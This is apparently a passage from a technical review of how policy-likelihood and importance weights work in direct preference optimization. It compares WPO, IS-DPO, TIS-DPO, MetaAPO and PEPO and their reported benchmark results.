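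*GAW-PO* (2026) reports both kinds of control for a version of DPO that gives each token of a rejected response its own weight, never above 1. Giving every token the average weight of 0.489 recovered much of the improvement in stability, so part of the benefit came from weakening the updates. The learned weights still beat equal weights by 2.09 points and random weights by 3.36.

*Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) reports a shuffling test for training that weights responses by human preference. For each combination of model and dataset, the researchers shuffled the weights ten times among responses to the same prompt. The real weights increased the model's preference for the responses people liked by more than any of the 40 shuffles did. If the assignment of weights made no difference, the real weights would have a 1 in 11 chance of beating all ten shuffles in a given combination.

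For OCRM, these controls would be of little use at an exponent of 0.001, because the real, equal and shuffled weights would be nearly the same. They need an exponent of at least 0.03, and many runs if the outcome is the final win rate. If the win rate varies across repeated runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, detecting a 2-point difference between two versions four times out of five takes about 16 runs of each. At 432 minutes per run with m = 2, those 32 runs would occupy a machine with eight A100 GPUs for almost ten days.

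Measuring proxy–gold agreement would take much less compute, because it doesn't require further policy training. The researchers could stop at the end of the first stage, sample new pairs from the policy, and label them with the gold model. They would then test three reward models on these pairs: the original, one retrained with equal weights, and one retrained with importance weights. The equal-weights model is needed because the policy has already learned to exploit the original's mistakes, so any replacement would have an advantage over the original. The weighted model would have to outperform the equal-weights model to show that the weights had made the reward model more accurate.

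## What does weighting by policy likelihood do in direct preference optimization?

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It usually runs on a fixed set of old comparisons, so the policy can drift away from the responses it learns from. Researchers have tried to correct this with weights based on the policy's probabilities. These weights have improved DPO in several experiments, but neither of the two main methods computes the correct importance weight for UltraFeedback, a dataset both were tested on.

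### The implicit reward

The best policy under the KL-penalized objective multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(score/λ) and rescales. DPO turns this formula around. If a policy π is the best one for some reward, that reward must be

r(x, y) = λ log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + λ log Z(x),

where π_ref is the reference policy and Z(x) is the rescaling factor for the prompt. The first term is the policy's implicit reward. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two responses to the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. Writing L(y) for log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] and σ(z) for 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), the loss on a pair is

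−log σ(λ · [L(preferred) − L(rejected)]).

Suppose λ is 0.1 and training has brought L to 5 for the preferred response and −15 for the rejected one. The implicit rewards differ by 2, and the loss is 0.13. If L were −5 and −25 instead, the loss would be the same, although the policy would generate both responses less often than the reference does. The loss doesn't prevent both probabilities from falling together, and the lost probability goes to responses that may not be in the data.

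### Weights that change with every step

In OCRM, the policy stays fixed while the reward model trains, so each comparison's weight stays fixed too. In DPO, the policy is also the reward model, so every training step changes the policy, the rewards and the weights. The software recomputes the weights for each batch from log-probabilities it already computes for the loss.

If the reference policy wrote the compared responses, the correct pair weight is

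w = exp(L(preferred) + L(rejected)).

The weight depends on the sum of the two log ratios, and the loss depends on their difference. The two pairs in the example have the same loss, but their weights are e⁻¹⁰ and e⁻³⁰.

The software has to treat the weight as a constant when it computes the gradient. Otherwise the policy could lower the weighted loss by making both responses less likely, which shrinks the weight without improving the ranking.

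### Weighting by the policy's likelihood

Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, introduced weighted preference optimization, the variant of DPO that served as a baseline for OCRM. They justify it with an imaginary resampling procedure. Take a prompt from the dataset, let the current policy write two responses, and look the pair up. If the dataset contains a label for exactly this pair, keep it, and otherwise discard it. After enough draws, each labelled pair appears with a frequency proportional to

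π(preferred | x) · π(rejected | x).

Nobody could run this procedure on real text, because the policy would almost never reproduce a recorded pair. Weighting each recorded pair by the product gives the same loss, up to a constant.

The products are tiny and vary enormously, so WPO replaces the probability of a response with the geometric mean of its token probabilities. This brings the weights into a usable range but leaves another problem. The policy's own responses get high weights on prompts where the next word is obvious, and low weights where many wordings would do. Zhou and colleagues wanted these responses to count about equally on every prompt, and tried two adjustments, which they call weight alignment:

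- Greedy alignment divides each token's probability by that of the most probable token in the same position.
- Sampled alignment divides it by Σᵥ π(v)², the average probability of a token drawn from the policy.

The table shows typical pair weights for the policy's own text on two invented prompts. On the first, the policy always chooses between three tokens with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. On the second, the probabilities are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01.

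| Weighting | Uncertain prompt | Confident prompt | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 0.17 | 0.80 | 4.8 |
| Greedy | 0.46 | 0.83 | 1.8 |
| Sampled | 0.78 | 0.87 | 1.1 |

### Results with old and new responses

Zhou and colleagues trained two models on about 63,000 UltraFeedback pairs, whose responses came from other models. They also built a hybrid dataset with six new responses to each prompt, five from the model about to be trained and one from GPT-4-turbo. GPT-4-turbo also provided new labels. They evaluated the trained models on AlpacaEval 2, in which an automatic judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with GPT-4-turbo's. The table gives average win rates over five runs, adjusted for the judge's preference for long answers.

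| Model | Training data | DPO | WPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-base, 7B | UltraFeedback | 20.6% | 24.4% |
| Llama-3-Instruct, 8B | UltraFeedback | 28.2% | 33.8% |
| Mistral-base, 7B | Hybrid | 37.9% | 42.0% |
| Llama-3-Instruct, 8B | Hybrid | 44.2% | 45.8% |

The standard deviations between runs were 0.5 to 1.7 points, so only the last gain could plausibly be due to chance. New data helped much more than weighting. Switching DPO from UltraFeedback to the hybrid data added 17.3 points for Mistral and 16.0 for Llama, while weighting the old data added 3.8 and 5.6. Some of the hybrid data's benefit may come from GPT-4-turbo having written some of the responses, labelled all of them and served as the opponent in the evaluation.

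Llama did better when trained only on the policy's own new responses than on old ones, while Mistral did slightly better with the old responses, and both models did best with the hybrid data. Zhou and colleagues attribute Mistral's result to the low quality of its own answers, since DPO then trains the model to imitate the better of two poor responses. Weighting by likelihood has a similar drawback, because it gives more weight to responses that resemble what the policy already writes.

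Much of WPO's gain came from weight alignment. On Mistral with UltraFeedback, likelihood weights reached 22.0 per cent without alignment, 23.0 with greedy alignment and 24.4 with sampled alignment. The unaligned weights therefore account for only 1.4 of the 3.8 points gained over DPO. Zhou and colleagues didn't test shuffled weights as a control.

WPO was more stable than DPO over five epochs of training on Mistral. DPO's performance fell sharply after the second epoch, while WPO's stayed roughly level, and DPO's best epoch on AlpacaEval 2 was still worse than WPO's. However, DPO had the higher average on six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning in all four settings, by 0.2 to 1.4 points. WPO trailed by the most on school mathematics with Llama and the hybrid data, where its accuracy was 66.7 per cent, compared with 75.1 for DPO.

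The same weights also work with other preference losses. They raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 25.0 to 29.4 per cent for IPO, which uses a squared loss, and from 14.9 to 21.1 for KTO, which needs no pairs. SimPO, which needs no reference model, gained only 0.4 points. The KTO and SimPO baselines were public models trained by other teams, so differences in training may have affected those two comparisons. The paper gives no matching DPO result for WPO's best-known result, a win rate of 76.7 per cent with Gemma-2-9b, so that figure doesn't show what the weights contributed.

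### Weighting the preferred or the rejected response

Zhou and colleagues also tried weighting each pair by the likelihood of only one of its responses. Using the rejected response alone worked about as well as using both. Using the preferred response alone was consistently worse than full WPO, and in most settings worse than ordinary DPO.

DPO lowers the probability of the rejected response relative to the preferred one. This achieves little if the policy would never have written the rejected response, and is more useful if the response is a mistake the policy does make. A good response can be worth learning from because the policy seldom writes it, but weighting by the preferred response's likelihood gives such examples less influence.

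One-sided weights also distort the implicit reward. In a separate reward model, weighting by the preferred response adds a bonus for responses with high weights. In DPO this bonus feeds on itself, because a higher implicit reward means a higher probability and therefore a higher weight. Suppose labellers prefer response a to response b with probability p, both have T tokens, and the reference finds them equally likely. With length-normalized weights and no alignment, training is in balance when L(a) − L(b) reaches:

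- log[p/(1 − p)] / λ for ordinary DPO or weights on both responses
- log[p/(1 − p)] / (λ + 1/T) for weights on the rejected response
- log[p/(1 − p)] / (λ − 1/T) for weights on the preferred response.

Zhou and colleagues used λ = 0.01. With p = 0.75 and T = 200, the three values are 110, 73 and 220 nats. Weighting the rejected response thus acts like a stronger KL penalty, and weighting the preferred response acts like a weaker one. For responses of 100 tokens or fewer, weighting the preferred response removes the balance, so the gap keeps growing.

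Short training runs may never reach that point. At a gap of 20 nats, the weights of two 200-token responses differ by only about 10 per cent. The result is therefore probably due mainly to the difference in usefulness between the two responses.

### The missing source probability

Ackermann and colleagues object that WPO's weight must also be divided by the source's probability. Without the division, responses that both the policy and the source favour are counted too heavily. This objection seems to conflict with the resampling argument, which is correct for the pairs in the dataset but doesn't account for the source's influence on which pairs got there.

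While the policy is still identical to the source, every weight should be one. But with token probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, sampled alignment gives the three tokens factors of 1.30, 0.65 and 0.22, so common wordings get extra weight from the first step. Taking the geometric mean over a whole response makes this error much smaller, since most responses contain both common and rare tokens.

Ackermann and colleagues accept that treating the source as uniform may be reasonable when nobody has access to it. They also describe WPO's improvement over DPO in their experiments as consistent, but WPO beat DPO in three of the six settings and lost in the other three.

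WPO may have done better in the original experiments because of where the data came from. UltraFeedback's responses came from other models, so many of them were unlike what the policy would write. Ackermann and colleagues' comparisons came from the same fine-tuned model that DPO and WPO started from, so the weights had less mismatch to correct.

### Dividing by the reference policy

Nguyen and colleagues include a denominator in their method, IS-DPO. They use the ordinary pair weight, with the reference policy as the source, and cap it. Their argument for doing so concerns the KL penalty. Let ρ be L(preferred) − L(rejected). When ρ is small, the DPO loss is approximately

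log 2 − λρ/2 + λ²ρ²/8.

The second term widens the gap between the two responses, and the third limits it. If the current policy had written the pairs, the average gradient of ρ² would be proportional to the gradient of the KL divergence from the reference, so the third term would work as a KL penalty. When the pairs come from the reference, the third term penalizes only the variation in L among the reference's responses. If the policy makes all of those responses less likely by the same factor, the penalty doesn't change, even though the policy is moving towards text that nobody has labelled. Exact importance weights make the average gradient of ρ² proportional to the KL gradient again.

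Nguyen and colleagues checked this on a problem with four possible actions. As they lowered λ and the policy moved further from the reference, the gradient of the unweighted penalty soon diverged from the KL gradient and could point the opposite way. The gradient of the weighted penalty stayed close to the KL gradient. Four actions are too few to produce the extreme weights that occur with text.

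They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on Reddit summaries for two epochs, using an 8-billion-parameter gold model for labels and evaluation. With a weak penalty of λ = 0.01, DPO and most of the other methods peaked after 30 to 40 per cent of the data and then got worse. IS-DPO kept improving or levelled off, at a much smaller KL divergence.

The best cap was log ε = 1.0 (ε is about 2.7 if the logarithm is natural), which gave a win rate of about 92 per cent against the dataset's preferred summaries. With such a low cap, the weights can't emphasize any pair strongly, so they work mainly by reducing the influence of pairs that the policy has moved away from.

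The maximum in the printed clipping formula is therefore probably a misprint. The abstract of the published conference version also describes a cap. A minimum weight of 2.7 would make most weights equal and stop them from shrinking, but Nguyen and colleagues' explanation of their results depends on the weights shrinking.

### Early stopping through shrinking weights

The average ratio π/π_ref on the training responses fell during IS-DPO training. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that fewer and fewer pairs contribute to the updates, so that training nearly stops by itself. With the weak penalty, this happened at a KL divergence of about 30 nats (a square root of about 5.5). Under the normal model, the median pair weight at that divergence would be e⁻⁶⁰, and only about one pair in 46 million would have a weight above one. The 30 nats may be an overestimate, because the paper's formula for estimating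 the divergence inverts one ratio.

For a separate reward model, a low average weight is a warning that the data no longer cover the policy's responses. In IS-DPO, a low average weight automatically slows training. This is useful because the alternative, stopping when the loss on held-out comparisons is lowest, doesn't work well. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, found that this rule did not select the best version of the DPO policy.

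IS-DPO's advantage could therefore come from stopping early rather than from learning more from each comparison. But with a stronger penalty of λ = 0.1, IS-DPO moved further from the reference than the other methods and also had a higher win rate, which suggests that it does more than stop early. Comparing IS-DPO with DPO stopped at the point where the gold model rates it highest would separate the two effects more clearly.

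How much shrinking weights slow training also depends on the implementation. Nguyen and colleagues used AdamW, which rescales each gradient by the size of recent ones. If all the weights shrink slowly, this rescaling largely cancels the reduction, and the steps stay about as large as before. The steps become small only if the weights fall faster than the rescaling can adapt, or become so small that AdamW's added constant dominates. Dividing the weights by their batch average would remove the slowdown completely.

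WPO reduces the weight of a response much less than ratio weighting does as the response becomes less likely under the policy. If a 100-token response becomes e³⁰ times less likely, its ratio weight falls by a factor of about 10 trillion, while its length-normalized likelihood falls by only 26 per cent.

### When other models wrote the responses

IS-DPO's ratio is correct only if the reference policy wrote the compared responses. Nguyen and colleagues don't state which model wrote the summaries in their main experiment. They also trained on UltraFeedback. Barla and colleagues point out that its responses came from a pool of models that included GPT-4.

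When the reference policy is in the denominator, every weight starts at one, even for a GPT-4 answer that the policy would almost never write. After that, the ratio measures only how the policy's probability for the answer has changed since training began. It can still slow training down, but it doesn't correct the original mismatch, and the argument about the KL penalty no longer applies. WPO gives unlikely answers less weight from the first step, but it doesn't account for how often the source wrote them.

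The benefit on UltraFeedback was small. IS-DPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 5.81 to 6.33 per cent, a difference of about four of the 805 instructions. χPO, which uses a stronger penalty for moving away from the reference policy, reached 6.85 per cent. On MT-Bench's 1-to-10 scale, IS-DPO scored 5.44 and DPO scored 5.39.

The gain was clearer on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's conversation dataset. The win rate against the dataset's preferred responses, as judged by a GPT-4 model, rose from 71.1 to 74.0 per cent, with standard deviations below one point over three seeds. Nguyen and colleagues had fine-tuned the reference model on those preferred responses, so it roughly approximates the models that wrote them.

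### Weights for individual tokens

A response-level weight applies equally to every token in a response. *TIS-DPO* (2024) instead gives each token its own importance weight and applies it to that token's log ratio in the DPO loss. Each weight depends on how much more probable the token is under a language model steered towards good responses than under one steered towards bad responses.

These token weights address a different mismatch from the one caused by policy training. DPO raises or lowers the likelihood of a response as a whole, even though a preferred response can contain poor sentences and a rejected one can contain good ones. Token weights can reduce this error even if the policy never changes. They don't measure how likely the current policy is to write the response, so they can complement a correction for policy drift but not replace it.

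### Learned weights

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling*, let a small neural network choose the weights. Their method, MetaAPO, mixes old comparisons with new ones from the current policy. For each old pair it computes

ℓ = log σ(λ · [L(preferred) − L(rejected)]),

which is higher the more strongly the policy favours the preferred response. The network turns ℓ into a weight w between 0 and 1. With probability 1 − w, the policy writes eight new responses to the same prompt, and a reward model picks a preferred and a rejected one. The policy then trains on both pairs, with weight w on the old pair and 1 − w on the new one.

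Every eight training steps, the network is updated on recent pairs while the policy stays fixed. The update lowers w for kinds of pairs where ℓ was higher for the new comparison than for the old one, and raises w where ℓ was lower.

The learned weight depends on the difference between L(preferred) and L(rejected), whereas an importance weight depends on their sum, so the learned weight is not a density ratio. Two old pairs with the same difference get the same w even if the policy would often generate one pair and never the other.

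Yang and colleagues ran an equal-weights control. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama-3.1-8B, and the share of prompts for which the method generated and labelled new responses.

| Method | Win rate | Prompts with new responses |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on old pairs | 25.2% | 0% |
| MetaAPO with both weights fixed at 0.5 | 37.7% | 67.1% |
| MetaAPO with a fixed formula instead of the network | 40.5% | 61.1% |
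| MetaAPO | 43.2% | 58.4% |

Adding new responses with equal weights gained 12.5 points, and learning the weights gained another 5.5. This is better evidence than most that the choice of weights matters, but Yang and colleagues use the weights to divide training between old and new data. Their method also needs a reward model to label the new responses, and DPO was designed to avoid needing one.

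### A test on speech

Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, compared DPO and WPO on models that read text aloud by generating speech tokens. The preferred response was always expert speech, either a human recording or the output of a stronger model, and the rejected response was the trained model's initial output. The table shows the percentage of words a speech recognizer got wrong (lower is better) on two test sets, with λ = 0.1.

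| Trained model and expert | Before training | DPO | WPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice, recordings | 3.9 and 4.3 | 4.6 and 6.3 | 4.8 and 6.6 |
| CosyVoice, synthetic speech | 3.9 and 4.3 | 3.3 and 2.6 | 3.2 and 3.3 |
| GPT-SoVITS, recordings | 9.5 and 4.3 | 18.1 and 5.3 | 13.0 and 4.6 |
| GPT-SoVITS, synthetic speech | 9.5 and 4.3 | 7.5 and 4.5 | 7.6 and 4.8 |

DPO had fewer errors than WPO in five of the eight comparisons and more in three, but the largest difference by far was WPO's advantage with GPT-SoVITS and recordings. The setting was unfavourable to WPO because the rejected responses already came from the model being trained. The weights therefore mainly reflected the likelihood of the preferred responses, and Zhou and colleagues had found that weighting by this likelihood alone was harmful.

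Lowering λ to 0.01 for CosyVoice with recordings raised the error rate on the first test set to 29.8 per cent for DPO and 25.6 per cent for WPO, so WPO's weights reduced the failure but didn't prevent it. Two other losses, APO-zero and NCA, stayed below 4 per cent. They score each response separately, so they can react when both responses become less likely. In this experiment, every expert recording that Vu and colleagues checked became less likely under DPO and WPO, while nearly all became more likely under APO-zero and NCA.

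However, a fall in the likelihood of preferred responses is not always harmful. When the expert was synthetic speech, DPO also made that speech less likely, yet CosyVoice made fewer errors than before training.

### Avoiding the need for a source probability

Barla and colleagues' method, PEPO, handles an unknown source without estimating weights. It splits the comparisons into two or more separate parts and trains a DPO-style policy on each, with a small adjustment that makes the implicit rewards more cautious. To generate text, it takes the lowest probability that any of these policies assigns to each response, applies a correction for each prompt, and rescales the results. For example, if two policies give one response probabilities of 0.4 and 0.5 and another response 0.3 and 0.01, the values before correction and rescaling are 0.4 and 0.01. A response that only one policy favours, perhaps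 because of a quirk in its share of the data, therefore becomes unlikely.

The theory behind PEPO still involves importance weights. The number of comparisons it needs to compete with a given policy π* grows in proportion to

E_data[(π*/π_data)²],

where π_data is the unknown source. This is the average squared importance weight of single responses, the same quantity that determines the effective sample size. PEPO avoids having to calculate the weights, but it still needs data that cover the responses a good policy would write. The bound also grows with the square of the number of possible responses, so it guarantees nothing at realistic sample sizes for text.

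In experiments with UltraFeedback, PEPO's win rate against the initial model on AlpacaEval 2 was 76.1 per cent for Llama and 87.2 for Mistral, compared with 70.7 and 82.8 for χPO, with each method at its best epoch. DPO's win rate rose during the first few epochs and then dropped, while PEPO's levelled off once the data were split into enough parts. Barla and colleagues didn't include WPO or IS-DPO in this comparison. PEPO generates text more slowly than a single DPO policy because it has to run every policy in the ensemble.
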